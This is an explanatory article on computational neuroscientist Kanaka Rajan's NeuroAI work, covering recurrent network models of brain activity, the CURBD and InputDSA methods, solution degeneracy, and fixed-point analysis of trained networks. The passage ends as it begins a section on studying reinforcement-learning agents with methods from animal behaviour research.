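# Kanaka Rajan on the exchange between neuroscience and artificial intelligence

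## Rajan's work and her case for exchange between the two fields

Kanaka Rajan is a computational neuroscientist at Harvard Medical School. She builds artificial neural networks that reproduce the activity or behaviour of real brains, then analyses how the networks do it, expecting that some of what she finds will also be true of brains. This work falls under NeuroAI, a recent name for research that uses neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) to study or improve each other. Rajan has spoken publicly in favour of exchange in both directions, though much more often for one than for the other.

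Rajan came to neuroscience from engineering. Her first degree was in industrial biotechnology, at Anna University in India, according to Rajan Lab's *Kanaka Rajan, PhD*. She started graduate school at Brandeis University, where she tried laboratory work. She then chose theory and took her doctorate at Columbia University with Larry Abbott, on how a brain reconciles incoming signals with its own ongoing activity, according to Stories of WiN's *Dr. Kanaka Rajan*. She went on to a fellowship at Princeton University. Mount Sinai's *Computational Neuroscientist Opens Doors for New Ideas and Talent to Thrive* records that she joined the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, in late 2018. She moved to Harvard in September 2023, where she is also a founding faculty member of the Kempner Institute, which studies intelligence in both brains and machines. The institute attracted her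 because it puts biologists, engineers and programmers in one place.

### Two directions of exchange

NeuroAI has no single agreed definition. In *NeuroAI*, a November 2024 essay in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses the word for two research programmes. One uses artificial networks as models of the brain, which lets researchers turn vague ideas about how neurons compute into something they can build and test. The other uses findings about the brain to design better AI. Zador notes that people often exclude from the term the use of AI as a plain data tool, such as the program DeepLabCut, which tracks animals' movements, since any science can use AI that way. Neuroscientists can also use their methods to explain what goes on inside an AI model, which belongs with the second programme because it is a way for brain research to help AI.

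Convolutional networks, which power many image-recognition systems, are an example of exchange in both directions. Their design drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's model of the visual cortex, and neuroscientists now use artificial networks as some of their best models of that cortex. Zador sees a "virtuous circle" in cases like this. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, is less optimistic and says the two fields "remain only loosely interconnected". Both can be right, because a few borrowed ideas have been very influential, and that does not require much regular contact between researchers in the two fields.

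### Units, weights and the recurrent network

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units and the connections between them. Each unit holds a number that represents how active it is. Each connection has a number called a weight, which determines how strongly one unit's activity raises another's (if the weight is positive) or lowers it (if the weight is negative). To train the network, a program repeatedly runs it, measures how far the result is from a target, and changes the weights to reduce the error. Because nobody writes the solution by hand, a trained network can do its job well while its builders have little idea how it does so.

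In the simplest networks signals run one way, from input to output. Rajan mostly uses recurrent neural networks (RNNs), whose units feed back on one another, so that activity can outlast an input and unfold over time. Rajan, Harvey and Tank (2016), in *Recurrent Network Models Of Sequence Generation And Memory*, use the standard equation:

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) + h_i$$

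- $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, one of $N$ units, and $dx_i/dt$ is the rate at which it changes.
- $J_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$.
- $\phi$ converts an activation into a firing rate. In this study it is the S-shaped curve $\phi(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which runs from 0 (silent) to 1 (firing at maximum).
- $h_i$ is the input that unit $i$ receives from outside the network.
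- $\tau$ is the time constant, here 10 milliseconds, which sets how quickly a unit responds.

The term $-x_i$ acts as a leak, so if nothing comes in, the activation shrinks to about 37% of its value every 10 milliseconds. A computer solves the equation in steps of one simulated millisecond. At each step it adds up the leak, the weighted firing of all the units and the outside input, then changes $x_i$ by a tenth of the total (1 millisecond divided by $\tau$).

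So a single unit loses information almost at once, while an animal can hold something in mind for many seconds. In *Bridging neurobiology and artificial intelligence with Kanaka Rajan* (2023), an interview with the website Neuro Central, Rajan describes this gap as the motivation for her research. She studies how fast neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) together produce learning, remembering and deciding, which take minutes or even years.

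### Building a sequence and taking it apart

In the 2016 study, Rajan and her co-authors addressed a small version of that question, spanning about ten seconds. Her co-authors Christopher Harvey and David Tank had earlier worked with Philip Coen to train mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. Patterns on the walls early in the run indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. The stretch in between looked the same on every trial, so the mouse had to remember the cue. As the mice ran, the experimenters imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in decisions and navigation, using a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron fires. Each neuron fired only briefly, one after another in a sequence that differed between left and right trials.

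Older models used wiring designed to produce the activity they were meant to explain. In some, each neuron excites the next one along a chain. In others, neighbouring neurons excite one another to form a "bump" of activity, and lopsided connections push the bump along. Rajan and colleagues found that a travelling bump of fixed shape could account for 40% of the recorded activity in data pooled across mice, but only 15% in data from a single mouse. The activity seemed too irregular for purpose-built wiring, so they began with random weights.

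Their first network had 437 units, one for each of 437 neurons that the experimenters had recorded in six mice. Before training, it captured about 0.2% of the variance in the recordings, which is next to nothing. The researchers then trained part of it, by a method they named Partial In-Network Training, or PINning. They picked some units at random and let only the connections leading out of those units change. At every time step a learning rule compared the signal arriving at each unit with a target that the researchers had computed from the corresponding real neuron, and corrected the adjustable weights. (For a network of 500 units, the learning took about eight minutes on a laptop.)

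Training 12% of the connections, about 23,000 of 191,000 weights, was enough for the network to capture 85% of the variance in the recordings. A larger network of 569 units, which had to produce a left or right sequence and keep the cue in memory through the delay, required training 16% of its connections.

Networks of this kind are data-constrained, meaning that they are trained so that each unit reproduces the recorded activity of a real neuron. A task-trained network learns only to perform a task, without using brain recordings. The 85% alone is not much of a discovery, since the training aimed for it. The 12% is more informative because it means that a mostly random network can produce an orderly sequence.

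To find out how the sequence arises, the researchers trained networks of 500 units on a cleaned-up sequence, for which training 8% of the connections was enough. They put the units in the order in which they fired and averaged the weights between units at each distance along the sequence. On average, nearby units excited one another and more distant ones inhibited one another, equally in both directions. When the researchers built a network from these averages alone, a bump of activity formed but stayed in place, because the pattern did not push it in either direction. A network built only from the deviations from those averages did not produce the sequence either.

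When the researchers added the departures from the average to the outside input and aligned the results across all units, they found the asymmetry that pushes the bump forward. The network cannot run through its sequence without a changing input from outside.

They also trained a network in which every connection could change. It learned the same sequence by the older mechanism, in which lopsided average weights move the bump on their own. Two networks can thus produce the same activity through different mechanisms, so a good fit to the activity alone would hardly show which one resembles the mouse's brain.

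Rajan and colleagues concluded that sequences in the brain may emerge through learning in circuits that start out largely unstructured, and that sequences may be a general way of holding short-term memories. Theorists had usually modelled such memories as fixed points, where a network remembers "left", for example, by keeping up one steady pattern of firing. On an index of how well the activity kept the cues apart, where 0 means that the memory has failed, a fixed-point network levelled off at 0.81 with 23% of its connections trained, while the network that matched the mice reached 0.85 with 16%. Sequences are therefore a workable alternative, though this does not show that mice use them to remember.

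The researchers also defend their method in the paper. If they had assumed a travelling bump and wired it in, they would have found one. Because they started from random weights, they could find a mechanism that nobody had thought of. That seems right, but they go too far in describing the models as free of "bias or assumptions", since they chose the learning rule and the share of connections that could change, and made up the outside input.

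### "Access to all the pieces"

Rajan's general argument for working this way is that researchers can take a model apart in ways they can't take apart a real brain. With a model, "we have access to all the pieces", she said in Caruso's *Building Models of the Brain to Take Them Apart*, an interview that Harvard Medical School published in December 2023. She compared a new model to a block of clay, which her group sculpts using what it knows of the biology until the model resembles the brain or behaviour being studied. She then takes the model to experimentalists, who compare it with the real thing, and the work goes back and forth between them.

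In the Neuro Central interview, Rajan says her team builds "lego-like" models out of RNNs and then takes them apart, a step she calls reverse engineering. The description of an earlier podcast episode, TWIML AI's *Modeling Human Cognition with RNNs and Curriculum Learning with Kanaka Rajan* (2021), also mentions her "lego models" and the question of whether they follow the same operating principles as the biological brain.

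The 2016 study supports the point about access. Rajan and her colleagues knew every weight in their network and could rebuild it from its averages to see what was missing. They could also add neurons. In one simulation, they had a network hold five memories as five sequences, then made the sequences so sparse that the memories failed. Adding a small group of units, 4% of the total, that fired in the same order on every trial restored the memories. From this they predicted that the real parietal neurons with no preference for left or right act as a "conveyor belt" that keeps sparse sequences going. Experimenters could not run that test on a living mouse, but they could look for signs that the prediction holds.

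Getting from the model back to the brain is harder, and Rajan's wording on this step varies. She told Harvard Medical School that taking models apart identifies principles that "may exist in the biological system", but told Neuro Central that it serves "to uncover how the real brain works". The study supports the first wording better than the second. Its 437 units stand for neurons from six different mice, so many of the network's connections join cells from different animals and cannot correspond to any real synapse. The outside input, which turned out to drive the sequence, was slowly varying random noise in place of the signals that actually reach the parietal cortex, which nobody had recorded. Anatomy offers some support, since training left the network with a few very strong connections among many weak ones, and other laboratories have measured a similar spread in real cortex. That is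 suggestive evidence at best for the particular mechanism, so Rajan's insistence on going back to the experimentalists seems a necessary part of the argument.

### Which direction she mostly argues for

In these two interviews, Rajan talks almost entirely about how AI can serve neuroscience. She told Caruso that the overarching goal is to understand the foundations of "natural and artificial intelligence", but her examples were a model of the zebrafish brain, the way animals learn tasks in stages, and social behaviour in mice. Her laboratory's statements have a similar emphasis. The heading of its statement in Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *NeuroAI* includes the new field's name, but the stated aim is to "reveal the operating principles of the real brain". The current profile in Harvard Medical School's *Kanaka Rajan, PhD* describes a group that uses brain data to build AI models to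 study how the brain works. The latest news there, from August 2026, is about CURBD, the group's method for working out how brain regions influence one another.

Rajan also uses techniques from machine learning to study the brain. One is curriculum learning, which means training a learner on easier versions of a task before harder ones. Engineers use it to improve performance, but Rajan told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, that her group had used it in RNNs "to figure out how real brains learn". At a public debate in Paris in July 2022 on how AI research can inform neuroscience, she doubted that one theory would ever cover both biological and artificial intelligence. Chorghay (2022) reports in *The Tale of Two Intelligence Fields* that she expected "a pile of models" instead.

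Rajan's plainest statement that AI needs neuroscience is one sentence in Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better* (February 2025), where she says that to truly improve AI, researchers need to "incorporate insights from neuroscience". Other claims of this sort come from people writing about her. The Harvard Gazette's *What electric fish can teach scientists about NeuroAI* (2025) describes her simulations of fish that communicate by electric pulses and suggests that such work could help in developing teams of cooperating AI systems, but it does not quote Rajan saying so. On her own website, Rajan Lab's *Press* page summarises her Neuro Central interview as being about efforts to build more efficient and adaptable AI by mimicking the brain, but the interview does not discuss that subject.

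## Artificial networks as models of brain circuits

Rajan's best argument for using AI in neuroscience concerns how brain regions drive one another, which no recording shows directly. In a 2023 interview with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, Kim's *Peeking inside the black box with recurrent neural networks*, Rajan criticised the habit of looking for the one circuit responsible for each function. She thinks it is a mistake to treat regions as independent, because so many connections run between them in both directions. She calls the brain a "network of networks", a phrase also in the title of a review she wrote with the neuroscientist Matthew Perich.

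Suppose experimenters record two regions, A and B, and find that activity in both rises just before a mouse turns left. A might be driving B, B might be driving A, or a third region might be driving both. The recordings contain each neuron's output, which depends on the sum of its inputs, but they do not show how much each source contributed to that sum. In an RNN fitted to the recordings, researchers can look up each contribution.

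### Splitting a region's input by its source

Rajan's group does this with a method it named Current-Based Decomposition (CURBD). It has four steps:

1. Build an RNN with one unit for each recorded neuron, and note which region each neuron came from.
2. Train the network until each unit's activity follows the activity of its neuron. The result is a data-constrained network, like the one in the 2016 sequence study.
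3. Read off the trained weights and sort them by region: those from A to A, those from B to A, and so on.
4. At each moment, multiply each weight by the activity of the unit that sends the signal, and add up the products separately for each source region.

For a unit $i$ in region A, the current arriving from region B is

$$I_i^{B \to A}(t) = \sum_{j \in B} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j(t))$$

where the weights $J_{ij}$ and firing rates $\phi(x_j)$ are those of the earlier RNN equation. The sum stands in for the electrical current that flows into a real neuron, hence the name.

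A unit in region A might receive signals from two units in its own region and two in region B. The weights from A are 0.8 and −0.4, and both sending units have an activity of 0.5, so A contributes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The weights from B are 0.6 and 0.2, with activities of 1.0 and 0.5, so B contributes 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, most of the total of 0.9. The weights stay fixed after training but the activities change, so the balance can shift from moment to moment. If both units in B fell to an activity of 0.1, B's contribution would drop to 0.08 and A would become the larger source.

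Perich, Arlt, Soares and colleagues, including Rajan, introduced CURBD in *Inferring brain-wide interactions using data-constrained recurrent neural network models* (2020). They first tested it on simulated regions where they knew every current, and it recovered the currents accurately. This test is necessary but fairly easy, because the simulated regions were themselves RNNs and the researchers could record every unit. A real brain is not an RNN, and experimenters usually record only a tiny fraction of it.

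The same researchers then applied CURBD to recordings from running mice, from macaques learning to associate cues with rewards, and from people retrieving memories. In an abstract on the seminar site World Wide, Rajan also lists zebrafish and raises the possibility of finding mechanisms that several species share. Nobody knows the true currents in any of these brains, so the method's results can't be checked against them and remain hypotheses about which region drives which, and when.

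Rajan has sometimes described it more boldly. World Wide's *Untangling brain wide current*, the abstract of a talk she gave in March 2021, presents CURBD as a framework for "in-vivo tract tracing". Tract tracing ordinarily means following nerve fibres through tissue to see which regions they physically connect. A CURBD weight is a different thing. *Functional connectivity drifts during sleep as a marker of fluctuations*, whose researchers applied the method to pairs of neurons in different regions during five-second stretches of sleep, notes that it picks up both direct connections and ones that pass through several synapses. A strong weight from B to A can therefore appear where no fibre runs from B to A at all. (The sleep researchers preferred CURBD to correlation-based methods because it has to reproduce the activity, which is a fair reason for using it.)

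Harvard's Kempner Institute publicised the method again in August 2026 with Day's *AI Framework Decodes How Brain Regions Talk to One Another* (2026). The Rajan Lab profile at Harvard Medical School says the announcement describes a "new AI framework" that could lead to treatments for depression, memory loss and movement disorders, though the framework was already more than five years old. A better map of the currents between regions might help someone design a treatment, but that would take many further steps, starting with showing that the currents are right.

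### Passive coping in zebrafish

Rajan's most persuasive use of a data-constrained network came before CURBD, in a study with Karl Deisseroth's laboratory at Stanford. Larval zebrafish are small and transparent, so experimenters can image neurons across almost the whole brain at once. In *Neuronal Dynamics Regulating Brain and Behavioral State Transitions* (2019), Andalman, Burns, Lovett-Barron and colleagues gave the fish repeated mild, inescapable shocks. The fish struggled at first but later became passive, a change that researchers use as a rough animal model of one aspect of depression.

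As the fish became passive, neurons in part of the habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, grew steadily more active. When the researchers activated these neurons, activity fell in the raphe nucleus, which supplies the brain with serotonin, and the fish became passive. When they inhibited the neurons, the fish did not become passive.

Rajan contributed the modelling. RNNs fitted to the imaging data suggested that altered interactions among neurons within the habenula were one cause of the change. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* describes the result slightly differently, as a change in the coupling between the habenula and the raphe. It also praises the approach for treating every region the same way, so that the analysis did not favour the circuit researchers already suspected.

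Switching the habenula neurons on and off shows that they help cause passivity, but it does not show that the connections among them changed, which is the claim the model added. Testing that claim would require measuring those connections before and after the shocks, or blocking the change and seeing whether the fish kept struggling. Still, the method searched the whole brain and identified a region that proved to matter, which is some reason to trust it.

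Rajan told Kim that she later worked with the same laboratory on zebrafish, using a framework she calls compositional modes. The framework identifies patterns of activity that span many regions and that the brain can combine to produce different behaviours. Her group found that a fairly small number of these patterns could account for behaviour across individual fish, even though the fish were behaving spontaneously, a result Rajan called somewhat unexpected.

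### How a good fit can mislead

The example above also shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the second unit in A and the second unit in B always have the same activity, which is 0.5 at the moment in question. If we swap their weights, giving the one in A 0.2 and the one in B −0.4, region A contributes 0.5 and region B contributes 0.4. The total is still 0.9, and it is unchanged at every other moment too, so the network reproduces the recordings exactly as well as before. But most of the input now comes from the unit's own region, which reverses the earlier conclusion. Real neurons rarely fire in perfect unison, but many fire in similar patterns, and the more similar the patterns are, the harder it is to tell from the recordings which neurons are responsible.

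Tatiana Engel, a computational neuroscientist then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and her colleague Mikhail Genkin found a related problem in 2020. "A model can make good predictions about data and still be wrong," Engel said in Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022), which describes their experiment. They generated artificial data from a system whose workings they knew, fitted flexible models to it, and ranked the models by how well they predicted new data. Some of the best predictors were furthest from the system that had generated the data.

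As a remedy, Engel and Genkin fitted models to separate samples of data and kept the features that the models had in common, because a system's true features are the same in every sample while the noise differs. This method identified the correct model of the artificial data. On real brain recordings, it produced similar models from different samples, which is encouraging. Researchers could apply the same idea to CURBD by checking whether the currents agree across separate parts of a recording.

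Agreement of that kind would not help if every sample were missing the same thing, as is usually the case with brain recordings. If an unrecorded region C drives both regions A and B, and its signal reaches B slightly earlier, B's activity will predict A's. A network that contains only A and B will tend to attribute C's influence on A to B, however much data the experimenters collect.

*Accurate Identification of Communication Between Multiple Interacting Neural Populations* (Liu, Sacks and Golub, 2025) presents a model, MR-LFADS, designed to deal with this. It gives each recorded region its own RNN, with separate channels for signals from the other recorded regions and for input from anywhere else. Training penalises the use of each channel, but the penalty on outside input is ten times as heavy, so the model attributes activity to an unrecorded source only when the recorded regions cannot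 explain it.

In one test, Liu and colleagues simulated a network in which each region received a private stimulus, stored it, and passed a delayed copy to another region. Modellers often supply the known stimuli to every region by hand. When the team did this with a version of their model, it reconstructed the activity better than three established methods did, but it largely missed the communication between regions, because the supplied stimuli made the messages redundant. The version that inferred outside input recovered the communication accurately. Across 37 simulated datasets, MR-LFADS consistently did better than the established methods.

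It is unclear how badly input from unobserved regions affects CURBD. Liu and colleagues cite the 2020 CURBD paper among earlier methods and write that none of them can infer such input, but they did not include CURBD among the three methods they ran for comparison. The problem should be smallest for the zebrafish work, in which the researchers imaged most of the brain, and much greater for recordings from mice, monkeys and people, where most of the brain goes unrecorded.

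### Measuring how much solutions differ

Another difficulty is that training can produce different solutions. In the 2016 sequence study, the mechanism depended on how many connections could change. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) showed that even networks with identical settings could end up doing the same task in qualitatively different ways. When networks with different internal workings perform a task equally well, this is called solution degeneracy.

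Rajan's group tried to measure the problem by training 3,400 RNNs on four tasks common in neuroscience (Huang, Singh, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*). The tasks were to remember the latest of several on-off signals, compare two signals separated by a delay, generate sine waves, and track a position from information about movement.

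The researchers compared networks trained on the same task at three levels: their behaviour, the way their activity unfolded over time (their dynamics), and their weights. They then varied the difficulty of the task, the size of the network, and how strongly training reshaped the network's internal features, which machine-learning researchers call feature learning. They also tried structural regularisation, a penalty during training that favours simpler patterns of connections. The effects on degeneracy were as follows:

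| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less degeneracy | More degeneracy | Mixed |
| Stronger feature learning | Less degeneracy | More degeneracy | Mixed |
| Larger network | Less degeneracy | Less degeneracy | Less degeneracy |
| Structural regularisation | Less degeneracy | Less degeneracy | Less degeneracy |

The top row fits the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. This helps researchers who model brains with task-trained networks, since it suggests that a demanding task will push different networks towards similar dynamics. Researchers who want to study differences between individual animals could instead choose settings that increase the variety among networks.

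On harder tasks, networks grew more alike in their activity but less alike in their connections, which is a concern for CURBD because it calculates its currents from connections. The result does not carry over directly, because these networks learned tasks, while CURBD's networks learn to match recordings, which restricts them far more. But it suggests that researchers should trust a current only after training the network several times and getting roughly the same current each time. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) makes the same recommendation for RNNs that generate rhythms. In that study, a largely independent group of units producing one slow rhythm appeared in most training runs, while other parts of the solution varied.

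Even if all artificial networks solved a task in the same way, brains might solve it differently. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks one after another and penalising each new one if the activity of the earlier networks could predict its own. The later networks still learned the tasks, but they kept information in continually changing patterns, whereas ordinary networks tended to hold it in fixed points. Some of the later networks also performed better under difficult conditions that were absent from their training. Standard training seems to favour one family of simple solutions, and evolution may have favoured others.

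The paper from Rajan's lab answers part of the objection by showing that modellers can measure and reduce degeneracy. But it can't show that the remaining solution is the one the brain uses, which requires evidence from outside the model.

### What the speed of learning can reveal

One source of such evidence is how an animal learned a task. In *Curriculum learning as a tool to uncover learning principles in the brain*, Kepple, Engelken and Rajan (2022) asked whether learning times could distinguish between learning rules, the procedures by which a network changes its weights. They tested this with curriculum learning, the training in stages that engineers use to improve performance.

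The researchers trained RNNs on two tasks modelled on common neuroscience experiments, under three different curricula. Some networks used a rule that corrects the output towards a target, and others used a rule that sets a goal for the network's internal activity. After training, the two kinds of network were indistinguishable in their activity, so an experimenter who recorded only the trained networks could not have told which rule they had used. However, the curricula affected learning times differently under the two rules, and the researchers could use this pattern to tell the rules apart.

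This gets around degeneracy because systems that reach the same end state can be told apart by how they reached it. Rajan stressed to Kim that the approach needs only behavioural data. Laboratory animals already learn most complex tasks in stages, a procedure known as shaping, so the data should in principle exist. But few laboratories publish how long each stage took or compare different sequences of stages, and Rajan and her co-authors urged them to do both.

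The researchers demonstrated this only in artificial networks, which they knew had used one of two rules. An animal may use neither rule, or several at once, and a mouse's speed also depends on how thirsty or tired it is. Rajan told Kim it was "a pretty safe bet" that her group's models could be applied wherever experimenters had collected data during shaping on complex tasks. The models could certainly be applied to such data, but nobody has yet shown that doing so would identify the right rule.

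### Prediction and explanation

Correctly predicting the effects of an intervention is much better evidence for a model than a close fit to recordings, because a model that has copied the recordings by the wrong mechanism will often fail when someone disturbs the system. Liu and colleagues tested MR-LFADS this way on recordings from mice making decisions. They fitted the model without the trials in which experimenters had used light to silence part of the motor cortex, and it then predicted how the silencing would affect activity across the brain. This also seems the obvious next test for CURBD, because the currents it infers imply what should happen to one region when an experimenter silences another.

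The journal eLife's assessment of *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* found compelling evidence that RNNs with biological constraints generalise better to optogenetic perturbations than standard RNNs do. Wiring diagrams could also constrain models, but they are rarely enough alone because one diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work in which recordings from a small subset of neurons could identify the correct pattern. These findings support Rajan's emphasis on building networks from data, and suggest that combining several kinds of data would be better than adding more of one kind.

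Neuroscientists are now having a similar argument about far larger models. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain, which learn from vast amounts of brain data much as language models learn from text. Meta, Stanford University and the brain-implant company Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models in 2026. On 11 November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault published a debate in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on whether models that predict brain activity will help to explain it. They also discussed whether explaining it would require modelling the body as well as the brain.

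Unlike these models, Rajan's networks are small, and her group fits them in order to analyze how they work, so prediction is only the first step. Foundation models are harder to explain. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* points out that nobody can read an explanation directly from millions of parameters. Microsoft's researchers and their university colleagues therefore developed a method called generative causal testing. It turns a model's predictions about a brain region into a short hypothesis in words, such as that the region responds to descriptions of food, then generates new text to test the hypothesis on people in a scanner. Small networks make it easier to find a mechanism to test, but the experiment is still necessary, and Rajan too takes what she finds in an RNN back to experimentalists.

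## Using neuroscience's tools to explain artificial networks

A brain may not work the way its model does, but researchers can check an explanation of an artificial network on the network itself. Rajan told Kim that RNNs let researchers "peek inside the 'black box'", though she was describing models of brains. She doesn't appear to have claimed publicly that the same methods could explain large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the Salon article *We're offloading mental tasks to AI. It could be making us stupid*, Hlavinka (2025) quotes her comparing such systems to "brain control interfaces or implants", but she was talking about their effect on users' brains. Other researchers have argued for using neuroscience's tools on language models. Rajan's lab has used them on smaller systems, mainly RNNs that act in simulated worlds.

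### Finding where activity stops

*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) presents one of the basic methods for understanding how an RNN works. It treats a trained RNN as a dynamical system, in which the present activity of all the units determines how that activity will change next. At a fixed point, the activity doesn't change. Fixed points are useful because a network behaves almost linearly near them, and linear systems are easy to analyse.

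A single unit that excites itself with a weight of 2 is enough to show the idea:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 2\tanh(x)$$

This is the earlier RNN equation with one unit, no outside input, and time measured in multiples of $\tau$. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

The right-hand side equals zero when $x$ is 0, about +1.92 or about −1.92. Whether the unit stays at one of these values depends on the slope of the right-hand side there, which is $-1 + 2(1-\tanh^2 x)$. At 0 the slope is +1, so any small disturbance grows and the unit moves away. At +1.92 and −1.92 the slope is about −0.83, so a small disturbance shrinks to less than half its size within one time constant. A unit that starts at 0.5 therefore climbs to 1.92, and one that starts at −0.5 falls to −1.92. In either case, the unit stays there until an input pushes it past zero, so it stores one bit. If we lower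 the weight to 0.5, the only fixed point is 0, with a slope of −0.5, and the unit returns to 0 after any input ends, keeping no record of it.

Nobody can find the fixed points of a thousand units by solving the equation on paper. Running the network isn't enough either, because it settles only at the stable ones. Sussillo and Barak had a computer search for states that minimise

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}|F(x)|^2$$

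where $F(x)$ is the rate of change of all the units together. This quantity is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, so a search from many starting states can find both kinds. It also finds places where the activity moves very slowly, which can be informative too. A matrix of slopes, with an entry for each pair of units, then replaces the single slope and reveals the directions in which small disturbances grow. At some fixed points, which mathematicians call saddles, disturbances grow in a few directions and shrink in all the others.

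Sussillo and Barak tried this on a network of 1,000 units that they had trained to store three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to keep the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two each had four unstable directions and served no obvious purpose.

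The eight stable points were predictable from the task, but nobody had designed the saddles. To find out what the saddles did, the researchers raised the strength of an input pulse in small steps. As the pulse got stronger, the activity came closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the new memory. Changing the input in this way tested the mechanism, and the network responded as the analysis implied.

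### Judging reviews with a line of fixed points

Sussillo later worked with colleagues at Google Brain and Stanford on a more practical task, training RNNs to judge whether a piece of text was positive or negative. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used four RNN designs and three datasets, the largest of which held 500,000 Yelp reviews.

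In each design they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a single curve. Neuroscientists call this a line attractor, and it was already part of a 1996 theory of how the brain keeps the eyes still. A word such as "delicious" pushed the network's activity towards one end of the line and "mediocre" pushed it towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The network's classification of the review depended on where the activity was when the review ended.

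The linear approximation also shows how long the network retains each word. An effect that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ with every new word lasts roughly $1/|\ln \lambda|$ words, which is about 10 words when $\lambda$ is 0.9 and about 1,000 when it is 0.999. In the network the researchers examined most closely, the slowest-fading effect lasted about 1,000 words, longer than the average Yelp review of about 175.

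So the networks were mostly counting positive and negative words. Counting can't be the whole explanation, since it ignores word order and would get "not bad" wrong. On the Yelp reviews, three of the four network designs were about two percentage points more accurate than a simple model that ignores word order, so they had presumably learned more than counting. On IMDB film reviews, though, the simple model beat all four. When the researchers replaced the network with its linear approximation, the error was only about 10% at each step, but the errors built up and the approximation classified reviews much worse than the network did.

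*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined the missing part, how context changes a word's effect, with a simplified task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, and it also had shorter-lived patterns of activity associated with each modifier. The approach can also be applied to tasks with more than two categories. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the fixed points for three categories form a triangle instead of a line, and each further category adds a dimension.

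### Comparing networks that receive different inputs

Because of solution degeneracy, researchers often need to measure how alike two networks are inside. An existing method, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), compares how their activity unfolds over time but ignores outside input. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *InputDSA*, a team that includes Rajan, extended it to systems that receive input. They approximate each system by

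$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

where $x_t$ is the system's state at step $t$ and $u_t$ is its input. $A$ describes what the system does by itself, and $B$ describes how the input enters.

Suppose one system has $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.1$, while another has $A = 0.1$ and $B = 0.9$. If the input stays at 1, both settle at a state of 1 and look identical. If the input then drops to 0, the first system is still at 0.81 two steps later because its state depends mostly on its previous state. The second depends mostly on its input, so it has fallen to 0.01 by then.

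For larger systems, InputDSA traces an input's effect at each successive step, given by $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and so on. It then rotates one system's coordinates until its effects match the other's as closely as possible, and the remaining mismatch is the distance between the systems. Researchers can also compute separate distances for $A$ and $B$.

Unrecorded units complicate this, as unrecorded regions do for CURBD. An input that reaches an unrecorded unit affects the recorded ones a moment later, and a simple fit wrongly includes this indirect effect in its estimate of the input's direct effect. Huang and colleagues used a technique from control engineering to separate the two.

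They tested it on four kinds of simulated system, made by pairing two versions of $A$ with two versions of $B$. Each system had 20 dimensions, but the method had access to only two. They scored how cleanly the distances sorted the systems into the correct groups, with 1 as a perfect score. In one example, InputDSA scored 0.94 for the systems' own dynamics, against 0.68 for the simpler fit and 0.6 for the original DSA. For the effects of input, it scored 0.83, against 0.19 for the simpler fit. InputDSA also consistently scored highest across 100 repetitions.

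Huang and Rajan's Kempner Institute article *InputDSA* (2026) describes what the method found in 15 simulated flies. Each fly was an RNN trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to track an odour to its source in a windy arena. The researchers compared the five best flies with the five worst. The networks' own dynamics did not differ significantly between the two groups, but their responses to input did. Smell and wind acted more strongly and directly on the networks of the successful flies. These flies also became more alike in how they responded to input, while the unsuccessful flies became more varied.

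That narrows down the likely reason for failure, but a comparison of ten networks can't show that changing a failing fly's input connections would make it succeed.

The team used the same method on recordings from rats that heard clicks on both sides and had to turn towards the side with more. Around the moment a rat committed to a choice, its brain activity began to depend less on the clicks and more on the brain's internal dynamics. This matched the findings of the researchers who made the recordings.

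Other groups have begun to use these methods. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) compares the best and worst of 100 networks across three reinforcement-learning environments. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) uses the original DSA to compare models of human cognition.

### Studying agents as if they were animals

Engineers usually judge a reinforcement-learning agent by how much reward it earns, but this gives little information about how the agent earns it. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Rajan's lab, proposes studying such agents with methods from neuroscience and ethology, the study of animal behaviour.

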